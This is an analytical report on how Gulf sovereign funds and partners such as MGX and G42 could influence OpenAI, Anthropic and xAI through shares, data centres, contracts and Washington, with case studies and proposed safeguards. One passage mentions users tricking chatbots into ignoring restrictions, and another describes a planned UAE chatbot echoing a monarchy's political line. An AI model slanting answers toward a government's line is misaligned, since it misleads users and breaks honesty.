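The best documented case involves OpenAI and G42. OpenAI was working with G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE's government, according to *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026). The chatbot would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would express a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The two companies were still settling the details when the article appeared in February.

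OpenAI would adjust an existing model for this rather than train a new one. It would do so through post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model answers. The rest of the world would keep the ordinary ChatGPT, and so would the UAE's public, except where Emirati law prohibits the content. In those cases, OpenAI planned to tell users that the law had restricted the answer.

This is the clearest sign that a Gulf government might change what a lab makes. If OpenAI delivers a chatbot that repeats the monarchy's line, it will have built a political product for an autocracy. The notices would make the restrictions on ordinary users more honest than silent censorship, but they would not restore the missing information. For people outside the UAE, it matters more whether such changes would ever reach the global version, and nothing in Albergotti's report suggests they would.

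Outside researchers could check this by asking the Emirati version and ordinary ChatGPT in both Abu Dhabi and London the same questions about the UAE's rulers, and repeating the test after each update. If only the Emirati version flattered the monarchy, the influence would be real but local, but it would be far more serious if the answers in London changed too.

Albergotti doubts that governments will control chatbots as effectively as they controlled social media. Users can sometimes trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, or run an open model on their own devices. He also notes that Facebook, Google and Apple have long censored content to operate in some countries. Many of the governments they obeyed were not significant shareholders. The UAE could have asked OpenAI for the same chatbot even if MGX had never invested.

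The four November agreements extended Abu Dhabi's relationship with OpenAI and covered uses from government permits to Mubadala's investments (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). Abu Dhabi's crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, watched the signing (Gulf News, 2026, *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI*). The state oil company ADNOC also signed a multi-year contract with OpenAI and G42. ADNOC says it will be the first energy company to use Frontier, OpenAI's system for running AI agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents*).

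The leverage these contracts create depends on their share of OpenAI's revenue, which is not public. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so it is unlikely to depend on a few state contracts the way Cerebras depended on G42. But ending a contract for a government's permit system would disrupt both sides.

### Influence through Washington

A Gulf state that wants something from a lab can also ask the American government, which decides where the lab may send chips and models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used this power to restrict exports of two Anthropic models. Asking the government works if it wants something from the Gulf state and is willing to change how it treats the labs in return.

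The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, in AI infrastructure, chips, energy and other sectors. In October 2026 its ambassador wrote that the plan was ahead of its first-year targets, but he did not say what they were. He also wrote that the UAE's investment and spending so far came to hundreds of billions of dollars, but he did not show how the projects he listed added up to that, according to EconoTimes (2026).

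The pledge averages $140 billion a year. Patterson cites an estimate that seven of the largest Gulf sovereign funds, from several countries, invested $119 billion worldwide in 2025. The UAE alone would have to invest more in one country each year than all seven funds invested worldwide that year. The total is not impossible, because the pledge may also count purchases and private investment, but it is better read as a political promise than as a budget.

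In July 2026 the Commerce Department eased its export rules for the UAE. Before then, companies generally needed a licence to send advanced AI chips there. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out who no longer does:

| Recipient in the UAE | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies | No licence needed |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
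| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | No licence needed |
| MGX | Licence needed, but Commerce intends to review applications favourably |
| Other companies, including Anthropic | Licence needed unless Commerce approves the company |

The department gave several reasons for the change, including the UAE's help against Iran, its improved controls on sensitive goods and its investment in the American economy, which the department valued at over $1 trillion. Investment was therefore part of the official case, but it is impossible to tell how much it mattered, because the UAE's military cooperation could have been reason enough. The Trump family's business with a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon makes the role of investment even harder to judge.

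The list of approved American companies is better evidence about the influence of shareholdings. MGX has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, but only OpenAI and xAI are on the list. Amodei's opposition to putting Anthropic's data centres in the Gulf probably explains Anthropic's absence better than its shareholders do. Apple and Meta are also on the list, and neither needed MGX's money.

The rule makes it easier for OpenAI to build in Abu Dhabi but does not require it to. In return, the UAE promised Washington that it would support data centres in the US at least as large as the ones it builds at home. If it keeps that promise, labs will have more capacity in the US and less reason to depend on the Gulf.

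An American official pressing a lab to accept a Gulf government's terms would be evidence that Gulf states can influence labs through Washington. The pledge would seem to give the Emirates much less influence if the administration repeatedly refused their requests while the investment continued.

### What a fund can learn

As an investor, a fund can learn things that help it or its government elsewhere. To do this, it needs a right to the information or executives willing to talk. It also needs someone who can use what it learns, as MGX has in Sheikh Tahnoon.

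MGX follows the labs' finances. Varghese reports that at an October 2026 board meeting, its directors noted strong revenue growth at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Investors ordinarily have this kind of information, and newspapers often publish revenue figures for both companies, so it is not evidence that MGX has seen technical secrets.

Financial information could still be useful in a negotiation. A fund could time a demand better if it knew a lab had three months of money left, and could judge its bargaining power better if it knew other investors had withdrawn. Anthropic now has to give all its shareholders financial information at the same time, which mostly removes this advantage. OpenAI can still give some investors more information than others.

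A lab's partners may learn more about it than its shareholders do. The operator of a data centre can see how many chips arrive and how much electricity they use, which helps it estimate the size of a training run. A company that helps adapt a model learns where the model's restrictions are and how the lab adjusts them. G42 has both roles with OpenAI in the UAE, and neither depends on MGX's shares. Careful contracts and security can keep the model weights away from G42, but it would still learn some things about OpenAI's work through these roles.

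The July rule also makes it easier to share some controlled technology. American law treats giving controlled technical information to a foreigner as a "deemed export", even inside the United States. For approved recipients, the new exception covers some deemed exports to UAE nationals. This removes one legal obstacle if a lab chooses to share covered technology with an Emirati government agency, but it does not give a shareholder any right to a lab's secrets. For G42 and Core42, the rule covers only the chips and related items.

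Access to technical information would become a leading concern if there were proof that a Gulf investor had received it from a lab. If OpenAI's eventual prospectus showed that investors had received only financial reports, the concern would be much smaller, at least as it applies to shareholders.

### Owning shares in rival labs

MGX owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which compete with one another. An investor in rivals could pass secrets between them, or encourage them to compete less because a price war would lower the value of all its shares. It could also threaten one lab at less cost to itself, because gains on its shares in the others would offset part of its loss.

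Suppose a fund owns 2% of two labs, and its refusal to invest more in the first moves $10 billion of value to the second. The fund loses $200 million on the first lab and gains $200 million on the second. A fund that owned only the first would have lost $200 million overall. Owning both makes a threat to withhold investment easier to believe. But the fund also gains nothing financially from helping either lab beat the other, so it has less reason to pass secrets between them.

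MGX's board reviews its investments in competing labs, so no internal barrier separates them at that level. There are no reports that MGX has passed one lab's plans to another or asked two of them to coordinate. Each lab also knows that MGX invests in its rivals and can decide what to tell MGX. Many other large investors own shares in several AI companies, so common ownership is not unique to Gulf investors.

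An investor in every lab might prefer them all to be more careful, since a serious accident at one could bring regulation that hurt the others. When MGX joined Anthropic's May round, it said in a press statement that the money would support research on safety and interpretability, the study of how models produce their answers. No one has reported that MGX has asked OpenAI or xAI to do more safety research.

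### What happened during the war with Iran

The war that began in early 2026 tested whether the labs could rely on Gulf money and Gulf sites. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iran struck Gulf cities and energy plants and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil and gas. Gulf governments lost income and had damage to repair, and the World Bank cut its forecast for Gulf growth in 2026 to 1.3%, from 4.4% the year before.

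Some Gulf states considered investing less abroad. The Siasat Daily's *Gulf states weigh pulling investments from US, as war impacts budget* relayed a Financial Times report that three of the four largest Gulf economies were reviewing their contracts. They wanted to know whether they could reduce future commitments and use force majeure clauses, which excuse a party from its obligations after an extraordinary event.

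Gulf funds' investment did not fall during the Iran war. PIF, Mubadala and QIA invested almost $25 billion in the first quarter, even though the war took up nearly a third of the quarter, according to Semafor's *War or peace Gulf wealth funds keep investing*. Semafor's *Gulf funds step up dealmaking despite Iran war* (2026) reported that five large Gulf funds spent almost $26 billion from March to May, a faster rate than over the previous five years. A June report by the research firm Global SWF, quoted in The National's *No slowdown in Gulf sovereign investments amid Iran war* (2026), found "no sign of slowdown (yet)".

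The funds also kept investing in the labs. MGX co-led OpenAI's round in March, and both MGX and QIA joined Anthropic's in May. PIF announced in April that it would reduce the international share of its investments from 30% to 20%, but Patterson thinks this came more from its long-term strategy than from the war. The cut could still matter for xAI, since PIF owns HUMAIN.

Iranian drones hit three Amazon data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon then advised customers to consider moving their work out of the Middle East, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*. In April, Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened Stargate UAE with "complete and utter annihilation", according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI's $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

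OpenAI and its partners continued anyway. The campus received its first Nvidia chips in May, Hancock reported, and G42 has since finished the first two buildings. Altman signed new agreements in Abu Dhabi almost seven months after the threat. No lab is known to have cancelled a Gulf project because of the war, though some may have quietly moved future capacity elsewhere.

The war is good evidence that Gulf funds do not abandon American AI easily. Semafor argues that anger at Washington was never likely to drive them away, because Gulf investors could not find competitors to OpenAI and Anthropic outside the United States. CSIS expected Gulf governments to seek more independence from Washington but thought this was unlikely to redirect their technology investment. If both are right, a Gulf fund's threat to leave would be hard to believe.

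The war is weaker evidence of what would happen if a Gulf government quarrelled with a lab. The funds had no reason to punish OpenAI or Anthropic for the fighting, and they kept investing, so the labs never had to manage without their money.

Patterson makes the strongest case that losing Gulf money would hurt. She argues that no equally large source is available to replace it, since the funds of Japan, Norway and Singapore are smaller than the Gulf funds combined or invest differently. Her argument is about all the Gulf's money and the whole American technology industry, so it does not show that one fund has power over one lab. Anthropic's listing also weakens her argument, because the company and its selling shareholders raised $119.5 billion in November, about as much as the seven large Gulf funds invested worldwide in 2025. But OpenAI struggled to raise $20 billion that autumn, which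 suggests that her warning still applies to a lab that investors are less eager to fund.

### What Gulf investors could lose

The United States has strong leverage over the UAE through chips. G42 and Core42 will lose their licence-free access in April 2027 unless the Commerce Department acts. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply for approval again. This lets American officials reconsider G42's position just as the Abu Dhabi campus is expanding. Data centres are useless without chips, so Abu Dhabi has good reason to avoid a dispute with an American lab that Washington supports.

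The condition that G42 become an American company may bring more of its business under American law, but it would not make G42 independent of Abu Dhabi or change who has access to its executives. If Sheikh Tahnoon still controlled G42, CFIUS would still treat it as a foreign person.

The president can also freeze property belonging to a foreign state or its citizens under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, after declaring a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. A frozen fund could not sell its shares or collect the money. The US government would be very unlikely to freeze assets over a company dispute with the UAE, which it calls a Major Defense Partner. A freeze would probably also frighten other governments into moving their money.

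Sovereign investors have become more exposed to the US government's power to freeze their assets. The United States received about 28% of the world's disclosed sovereign investment in 2021 and over 41% in 2025, according to IFSWF's *Concentration and Convergence* (2026). A state that keeps much of its savings in the United States has more to lose from a confrontation with Washington, even if nobody mentions a freeze.

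Owning shares gives a fund a reason to protect the lab. If MGX owns about 268 million Anthropic shares, its stake was worth nearly $24 billion on the second day of trading, and a 10% fall in the price would cost it $2.4 billion. A political favour that damaged Anthropic's reputation would have to be worth a lot to MGX to justify that risk. But this incentive does not discourage favours that leave the share price unchanged or raise it, such as a new data centre in Abu Dhabi or a profitable contract with the emirate's police.

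### Which of these need shares?

Only influence through ownership of rival labs requires shares by definition. The others depend on them much less:

| Channel | Could a state use it without owning shares? | What owning shares adds |
|---|---|---|
| Next funding round | Yes, by offering to invest for the first time | A record of investing, which makes the offer more credible |
| Computing sites | Yes | Easier contact with executives |
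| Government contracts | Yes | Little |
| Influence through Washington | Yes | A small part of a much larger investment pledge |
| Information | Partly, as a partner or customer | Financial reports and any negotiated access |
| Rival labs | No | The whole channel |

A fund's financial leverage over a lab comes from the shares it might buy next. MGX's existing stake doesn't give it this leverage, because the lab already has the money and MGX has an investment to protect.

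The only threat that requires already owning shares is the threat to sell them. MGX's estimated 268 million Anthropic shares equal nearly a quarter of the number sold in the listing, and selling them all at once would probably push the price down for a while. A lower price would upset employees who are paid partly in stock and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. But MGX would get a poor price for its shares, and other investors could buy them cheaply, so the threat could work only once.

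If MGX sold all its OpenAI shares, G42 would still be developing the Abu Dhabi campus and working with OpenAI on its Emirati contracts, and the UAE's pledge to Washington would still stand. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX and G42, so he could still raise any of these subjects with Altman in a single conversation. A rule that covered only shareholdings would therefore miss most of Abu Dhabi's leverage over OpenAI. Anthropic has fewer known ties of this kind in the Gulf, and the money from its listing weakens any threat to withhold funding for now. It would become more exposed if it built data centres or signed large government contracts there, even if MGX bought no more shares.

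## What do earlier state shareholdings show?

Economists have studied thousands of purchases by sovereign wealth funds since the 1980s. The funds seldom took board seats abroad, but many of the companies they bought into later did business with the fund's government or its other holdings. Share prices rose less after a state fund's purchase than after a similar one by a private investor. Most of this research covers listed companies and much larger stakes than Gulf states have in the labs. Twitter, Uber and GlobalFoundries, three technology companies with Gulf shareholders, are closer comparisons in some ways.

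### Which companies do state funds choose?

*Friends or Foes* (Kotter and Lel, 2011) analysed 417 investments by state funds and found that the funds preferred large, poorly performing companies in financial difficulty. Share prices rose when a fund announced its investment, but the fund had no substantial long-run effect on the company's performance or governance. Kotter and Lel concluded that state funds behave much like passive institutional investors.

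Their measures, such as profitability and whether the company replaced its chief executive, would have missed some kinds of influence. A fund might have persuaded a company to open a factory in the fund's home country without changing either. A company short of money also has more reason to please an investor, even if the fund chose the company only because its shares were cheap.

Politics seems to affect where the funds invest. Knill, Lee and Mauck (2012), in *Bilateral political relations and sovereign wealth fund investment*, used a two-stage model and found that political relations mattered more for whether funds invested in a country than for how much they invested there. Surprisingly, the funds preferred countries with which their own governments had weaker relations. *Determinants of Sovereign Wealth Fund Investment in Private Equity*, which covers 50 funds and 903 companies from 1984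 to 2009, found that funds were also more likely to buy into private companies where relations were weak.

A government might use investments to improve a poor relationship, or its fund might invest in less friendly countries only because the best companies are there. Neither paper can distinguish these motives. The pattern is also a poor fit for investments in the labs, because the UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia are all close partners of the United States.

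### What happens after a fund invests?

Dewenter, Han and Malatesta (2010), in *Firm values and sovereign wealth fund investments*, found more activity by the funds than Kotter and Lel did. They measured share prices around 227 purchases and 45 sales, and looked for later events suggesting the fund was monitoring or influencing the company. Slightly more than half of the companies had at least one such event.

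The most common kind of event was a business deal between the company and others in the fund's network of investments. This happened at 35.3% of the companies, according to *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Target Firms* (Del Giudice, Marinelli and Vitali, 2014). Dewenter and colleagues also counted decisions by the fund's government that helped the company. Many of these events were therefore favours to the company, and press reports cannot show whether the same deals would have happened without the investment. The funds sought an average stake of 27.5%, so the findings may not apply to a shareholder with 2%.

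A much smaller stake can still accompany a project in the investor's country. *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) gives the example of Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, which announced in 2009 that it owned about 0.6% of General Electric and wanted to become one of its ten largest shareholders. A year later the two companies set up a joint finance company with equal contributions. A UAE newspaper described the venture as part of the emirate's effort to build a financial industry and train its citizens. Moody's, the credit rating agency, later judged the venture's business weak and its profits modest.

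The three economists concluded that GE had apparently accepted the venture in return for Mubadala's capital. That is plausible, but many joint ventures disappoint their owners, and GE had commercial reasons to want a partner in the Gulf. The example is still closer to the labs' situation than most of the statistics are, because Abu Dhabi again has a small stake in an American company and wants that company's help building an industry at home.

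Research on American companies also links state investment to government business. *The Impact of Foreign Government Investments* (2011) examined large stakes whose owners intended to engage with management, and found that the companies' value rose along with contracts from the investor's home country. Because the study selected for active investors, it offers little evidence about passive ones.

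State shareholdings may also be connected to American politics. Calluzzo, Dong and Godsell (2017) found in *Sovereign wealth fund investments and the US political process* that companies' campaign contributions increased after a state fund invested. American law forbids foreigners to contribute to election campaigns, so a shareholding in a company that contributes could be useful to a foreign government. But the funds also tended to invest in companies that already contributed, and the increase does not prove that the funds asked for it.

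Funds sometimes use their power openly and for ordinary financial reasons rather than political ones. When the mining companies Glencore and Xstrata planned to merge in 2012, Qatar's fund, an Xstrata shareholder, pressed for better terms. A better price would have benefited every Xstrata shareholder. Del Giudice and colleagues cite this as a notable case of a state fund becoming more active.

### Do other investors expect interference?

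If investors think a state fund will put politics ahead of profit, a company's share price should rise less when the fund buys in than when a private financial firm does. Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson tested this by comparing 1,018 purchases by 19 state funds between 1980 and 2012 with 5,975 purchases by private financial firms. They measured each company's "abnormal return" over the three days around the announcement. This is the change in its share price minus the change expected from movements in the whole market.

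The average abnormal return was 0.84% for state funds and 4.82% for private investors. Much of this gap arose because state funds tended to buy smaller stakes in larger and more profitable companies, not because of politics. When the economists matched each state purchase with the most similar private purchase, the gap shrank to 1.31 percentage points, or $131 million for a company worth $10 billion.

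| Purchases by state funds | How much smaller the price gain was, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 1.31 |
| Stakes under 5% | 1.15 |
| Stakes of 5% or more | 1.52 (not statistically significant) |
| Companies abroad | 0.54 |
| Companies in the fund's own country | 5.28 |

The last two figures come from a different statistical model with a smaller sample, so they can be compared only with each other. They suggest that investors worried far more about a government's influence over companies at home, where it also makes the laws.

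A smaller price gain could mean that investors feared political interference, or that they expected the fund to be too passive to keep managers in check. State funds took board seats in only 6.74% of their foreign purchases, compared with 29.46% for similar private ones. But the price gain was smallest when a fund took both a board seat and a large stake, and it shrank as politically controlled funds bought more. Passivity would not explain this, so Bortolotti and colleagues favoured the political explanation.

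Three years after a state fund invested, the companies' return on assets (profit as a percentage of everything the company owns) had also fallen by 1.76 percentage points, while the matched companies had no significant change. The economists could match companies only on characteristics they could observe. If the funds tended to choose companies that were about to do badly for some other reason, it would be wrong to attribute the decline to the funds.

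The result for stakes under 5% is the most relevant to the labs, because it suggests that even small state shareholdings made investors slightly wary. But share prices reflect investors' expectations, including any prejudice against foreign governments, so they cannot show that a fund interfered.

### Do politicians and autocracies make worse shareholders?

*The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar, 2013) examined 2,662 deals by 29 funds from 1984 to 2007, comparing funds that had politicians among their managers with funds that did not. Funds with politicians made 45% of their investments at home, compared with 31% for the others. Funds with politicians also tended to buy into sectors where shares were expensive relative to earnings, and valuations in those sectors then fell.

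The economists thought political pressure was pushing these funds to support struggling local industries, though they wrote that they could not establish causation. They classed only two of the 15 Middle Eastern funds as having politicians in their management, so the results are weak evidence about the Gulf in particular. The average stake in the sample was also a majority, at 56.6%. The preference for projects at home seems the finding most likely to apply to MGX, because a fund can pursue that through a foreign company as well as a local one.

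*Taming Leviathan* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Loss, 2017) used the same deals as the 2015 paper and separated the funds by regime type. Compared with matched private purchases, the price gain was 1.57 percentage points smaller for funds from autocracies and 1.12 points smaller for funds from democracies. Autocracies' funds did worse when they took control or invested directly instead of through a subsidiary, while democracies' funds did better when they were more active.

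Gulf funds made only 204 of the 571 purchases in the autocratic group, while Singapore's two funds made more than half. In the democratic group, Norway made 402 of the 447 purchases, and Australia, South Korea and Malaysia made the other 45. The result could therefore partly reflect how Norway's fund differs from Singapore's. The 2015 paper scored each country's level of democracy instead of dividing countries into two groups, and found that the score had no significant effect on the price gain for state funds.

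*Taming Leviathan* also tested whether investors were reassured when a fund had more private-sector directors on its own board, and found no detectable effect. If that is right, a Gulf fund could not remove suspicion just by appointing such directors. But the measure was crude, because it counted anyone who had ever held a government post as a politician.

Del Giudice and colleagues, by contrast, studied 507 deals from 2000 to 2011 and found that companies performed better when a politician ran the fund, which they attributed partly to useful political connections. This may be consistent with politicians using their funds to gain influence. A lab that won large contracts through a Gulf shareholder would be more profitable, but also more dependent on that shareholder's government.

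### Twitter's Saudi shareholder and the Saudi agents

Prince Alwaleed and his company, Kingdom Holding, invested $300 million in Twitter in 2011 and owned more than 5% of the company by October 2015. That year, Twitter engineer Ali Alzabarah looked up private data from thousands of accounts on behalf of Saudi officials. Some belonged to anonymous critics of the government, whom the data could help identify.

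According to American prosecutors, an aide to Mohammed bin Salman, who later became crown prince, cultivated Ahmad Abouammo, a Twitter manager who helped prominent Middle Eastern users with their accounts. The aide gave Abouammo a luxury watch, and he later received at least $200,000. Prosecutors said an intermediary recruited Alzabarah, who had wider access to user data. Twitter's managers confronted Alzabarah in December 2015, and he left for Saudi Arabia the next day. A San Francisco jury convicted Abouammo in 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent.

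The shares probably played no part in the recruitment. Both men could access the data through their jobs, without a shareholder's help. Prosecutors did not accuse Alwaleed or Kingdom Holding of involvement. PIF did not buy its stake in Kingdom until 2022, and Alwaleed seems an unlikely agent of the crown prince, whose government detained him for nearly three months in an anti-corruption campaign that began in 2017.

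It is harder to tell whether the shares affected how Twitter responded. In December 2015 the company warned some users that government-backed hackers might have targeted them, but did not name Saudi Arabia. Six months later its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, met Mohammed bin Salman in New York. Twitter may have wanted to keep a large shareholder happy, but it may also have wanted to keep its millions of Saudi users and avoid disrupting a criminal investigation. Evidence that managers discussed Alwaleed's stake when deciding what to tell users would suggest that the shares did have an effect.

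Alwaleed and Kingdom kept their shares when Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022. Musk renamed the company X, then merged it with xAI in 2025. When SpaceX acquired xAI in 2026, any shares Alwaleed and Kingdom still held became SpaceX shares.

### Uber's Saudi director

PIF had much greater formal influence at Uber than any Gulf fund is known to have at a lab. It invested $3.5 billion in June 2016 for just over 5% of the company, and Yasir Al-Rumayyan joined the board. Saudi Arabia still banned women from driving at the time, and women made up about 80% of Uber's Saudi customers. Critics pointed out that Uber and PIF were both profiting from the ban.

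In October 2018 Saudi agents murdered Jamal Khashoggi, a journalist and critic of the government, in the kingdom's consulate in Istanbul. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, publicly said he was troubled by the reports and withdrew from an investment conference that PIF was hosting in Riyadh, even though the fund's head sat on Uber's board. Uber kept the fund's money and its director, but his response is still the best evidence in Uber's case that a large Gulf shareholder could not dictate what the company said.

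A year later Khosrowshahi compared the murder to a fatal accident involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. He told the news site Axios that the Saudi government had made a "mistake" and that people could be forgiven for mistakes. He also praised Al-Rumayyan as a director. Soon after the interview he contacted Axios to express regret, and he later called the murder reprehensible and said nobody should forget or excuse it.

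Khosrowshahi may have been trying not to offend an investor. Uber had already listed its shares, so he did not need PIF for another private round, but he still had to work with Al-Rumayyan. He may also have been defending his own decision to keep the Saudi money. Many executives whose companies had no Saudi shareholder returned to PIF's conference in 2019 because they wanted business there, which suggests that the prospect of Saudi money could soften attitudes even without a shareholding. No public evidence shows that PIF asked Khosrowshahi to say anything.

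### GlobalFoundries and its Abu Dhabi owner

GlobalFoundries shows what the American government will accept when a Gulf state has outright control. It was formed in 2009, when the chip company AMD spun off its factories with Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Investment Company (ATIC) as the main investor. ATIC later became part of Mubadala and bought AMD's remaining shares. The ATIC company that bought Anthropic shares from FTX in 2024 belongs to the same group.

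In 2015 GlobalFoundries took over IBM's chip factories, which had long supplied the Pentagon with some of its most sensitive chips. CFIUS cleared the deal, as it had cleared GlobalFoundries' original separation from AMD. The military work then depended on further safeguards. The Defense Department accredits the factories it trusts and checks how they handle its designs. Export rules bar foreigners, including the owner's staff, from seeing technical data about weapons without permission. For classified contracts, the FOCI rules limit what a majority foreign owner can see or decide.

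The US government has remained satisfied enough with GlobalFoundries to increase its commitment while Mubadala was still the majority owner. In 2023 the Pentagon gave the company a ten-year contract worth up to $3.1 billion, and in 2024 the Commerce Department awarded it about $1.5 billion to expand its American factories. There is no publicly known case of Abu Dhabi obtaining military designs through its ownership, although such a breach would probably remain secret.

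In 2024, the Commerce Department fined GlobalFoundries $500,000 for sending 74 shipments to a restricted Chinese company without a licence. GlobalFoundries had reported the shipments itself and blamed a data-entry error. The department did not accuse Mubadala of any role. American companies without foreign owners make similar mistakes, so the case is weak evidence about the effect of Abu Dhabi's ownership.

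ATIC planned a chip factory in Abu Dhabi but postponed it, while GlobalFoundries built a major new plant in New York State with large public subsidies. Although ATIC controlled GlobalFoundries, it did not move production home, probably because skilled workers, suppliers and subsidies were easier to find in America.

Abu Dhabi's reluctance to spend more on GlobalFoundries may have mattered more to the United States than any security breach. In 2018 the company stopped developing the next generation of chips because it would have cost too much. AMD and IBM had to rely on other manufacturers, and the Pentagon lost a possible domestic supplier of the most advanced chips. A private owner might well have made the same choice. The security safeguards controlled who could see military designs but did not require Abu Dhabi to keep paying for research that Washington wanted.

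### Why successful pressure is hard to see

If a company censors itself before anyone asks, as Amodei feared a lab might, outsiders have no request to discover. Khosrowshahi's remarks drew attention because he made them on camera, and if he had declined the interview to avoid the subject, outsiders would have learned nothing.

Successful requests also stay hidden because both sides usually want them to. A company does not want to admit that it gave in, and the fund wants to keep its reputation as a commercial investor. Outsiders are more likely to hear about requests that someone resisted or leaked, or that broke the law. The Twitter operation became public through a criminal investigation, but paying an executive's company for a contract is not necessarily a crime, so it might not be exposed that way. The known cases are a poor guide to how often pressure works, and may make successful pressure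 look rarer and cruder than it is.

Another problem is that the funds' choice of companies can make them appear to have influence when they have none. Suppose that 20 out of 100 companies already plan to open an office in the Gulf, and that a fund invests in ten of those 20. A year later all ten have an office there, compared with ten of the other 90. The investment appears to have caused the difference, but the ten companies would have opened their offices without it.

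Researchers can reduce this problem by checking whether the plans came before the investment. HUMAIN's data centre agreement with xAI, for example, came before its $3 billion purchase of shares. But a company may also make such plans to attract an investor, who then has influence before owning any shares. Internal emails, board minutes and testimony would be better evidence than dates of why the company made its plans, but outsiders rarely get them unless there is a lawsuit, a leak or a congressional investigation.

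### Which findings apply to the labs?

The findings about board seats and large stakes apply least to the labs. The state funds that worried investors most could choose directors or buy control, and no Gulf fund is known to have that power at the labs. In several of the tests by Bortolotti and colleagues, the market reacted better to a politically controlled fund's purchase when insiders and other large shareholders held more of the company. These owners may therefore help to keep a state fund in check, which would be reassuring about companies with controlling founders. The effect was small, though, and did not appear in every test.

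The Uber case applies only in part. By 2019 Uber had abolished the shares that gave its founder extra votes, so its board could dismiss Khosrowshahi, and Al-Rumayyan had a vote on it. No Gulf fund has such a vote over Musk, Amodei or Altman. If one of them softened his criticism of a Gulf ruler, he would more likely do so for money or business than to keep his job.

The earlier evidence on business ties applies much better to the AI companies, because such ties do not depend on votes. GE's venture with Mubadala and the many dealings that Dewenter and colleagues counted resemble OpenAI's data centre and government contracts in Abu Dhabi. Control by founders or a nonprofit would not prevent such deals if the people in charge wanted them. At Anthropic, the Trust's directors may see only the deals that reach the board.

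The risk that a state recruits employees applies to all three labs, whoever controls them. Chatbot conversations can reveal as much about a dissident as a Twitter account does, and model weights would be even more valuable to a state building its own AI industry. A government could recruit a lab employee with access and a motive like Alzabarah's without owning any shares in the lab.

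## What safeguards would limit a foreign state's influence, and at what cost?

A lab can remove most of the formal rights from a foreign state's shares without giving up much. It is much harder to stop a government from using data centres, contracts or the promise of more money to get what it wants. Measures to prevent this would slow deals that some labs want to make.

### What a lab can do alone

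| Safeguard | What it would prevent | What it would leave open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell states only non-voting shares | Using votes against managers or in a founders' dispute | Contracts, sites and future funding | Small, if the votes return on resale |
| Cap total state ownership | A gradual build-up to a large stake | Anything a small shareholder can do | Turning away money once the cap is full |
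| Refuse observers and technical information | Learning secrets as an investor | Learning them as a customer or landlord, or by spying | Some investors may offer less |
| Publish side letters | Secret written promises | Unwritten understandings | Investors lose confidentiality |
| Separate investment talks from other deals | Trading an investment for a contract or data centre | Officials who know about both | Slower deals |

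Anthropic's Class N shares would be a suitable safeguard. A state fund would have no votes while it held them, but it could generally resell them with votes at the normal price. The benefit would be small, though, because a fund with 2% of Anthropic has little voting power anyway.

Gulf funds have accepted limits on their influence before, as in Paramount's bid for Warner Bros. Discovery. When Mubadala bought the New York investment firm Fortress, it agreed to keep sensitive data in the United States and to have no direct access to daily management, Roll reports. QIA, which describes itself as an engaged shareholder, would have more reason to object to such limits than a fund that rarely votes.

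A cap on total state ownership would probably not affect today's investors. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI is seeking, a 5% cap would let states own $62.5 billion of its shares. The cap would guard against a state slowly building up a large stake. OpenAI could write one into its charter before it lists, much as U.S. airlines' charters limit foreigners' votes. It is late for Anthropic to do the same, because under Delaware law a new ownership restriction generally does not bind existing shares unless their holders agree to it.

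Refusing to give state investors board observers or technical information would do the most good relative to its drawbacks, since secrets are probably worth more to a state than a few votes. But CFIUS usually can't review a small stake without such rights, so no official checks whether the lab keeps its promise. OpenAI could fix this by making the promise to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who already enforce its other commitments. Anthropic could ask the directors elected by its Trust to inspect a log of executives' contacts with state investors.

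Publishing side letters matters most at OpenAI, because Anthropic has already filed its main investor agreements. If OpenAI's investors insisted on confidentiality, the company could instead publish a list of each state-linked investor's special rights, or state that they have none.

The last safeguard in the table addresses the largest source of leverage but is the hardest to apply. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX and G42, so separate negotiating teams at OpenAI would still deal with the same man. A waiting period would be stricter, but MGX bought OpenAI shares about every three months on average up to March 2026. A ban on signing Emirati contracts within six months of a purchase would have forced OpenAI to choose between the investor and the contracts.

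Requiring independent approval of deals with state shareholders would be more practical. American listed companies must disclose significant transactions with anyone who owns more than 5% of their voting shares. A lab could apply the same rule to every state shareholder, however small its stake, and require directors with no part in fundraising to approve the deals. OpenAI could still build in Abu Dhabi, but directors other than Altman would have to decide that the project made sense without MGX's money.

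### Suspending a state's votes

*Sovereign Wealth Funds and Corporate Governance*, a March 2008 paper by the American law professors Gilson and Milhaupt, proposed that shares in any company should lose their votes while a foreign state owns them and regain those votes when the state sells to a private buyer. Abu Dhabi funds had recently bought 8.1% of the chipmaker AMD and securities convertible into 4.9% of Citigroup, and politicians were asking what such investors wanted.

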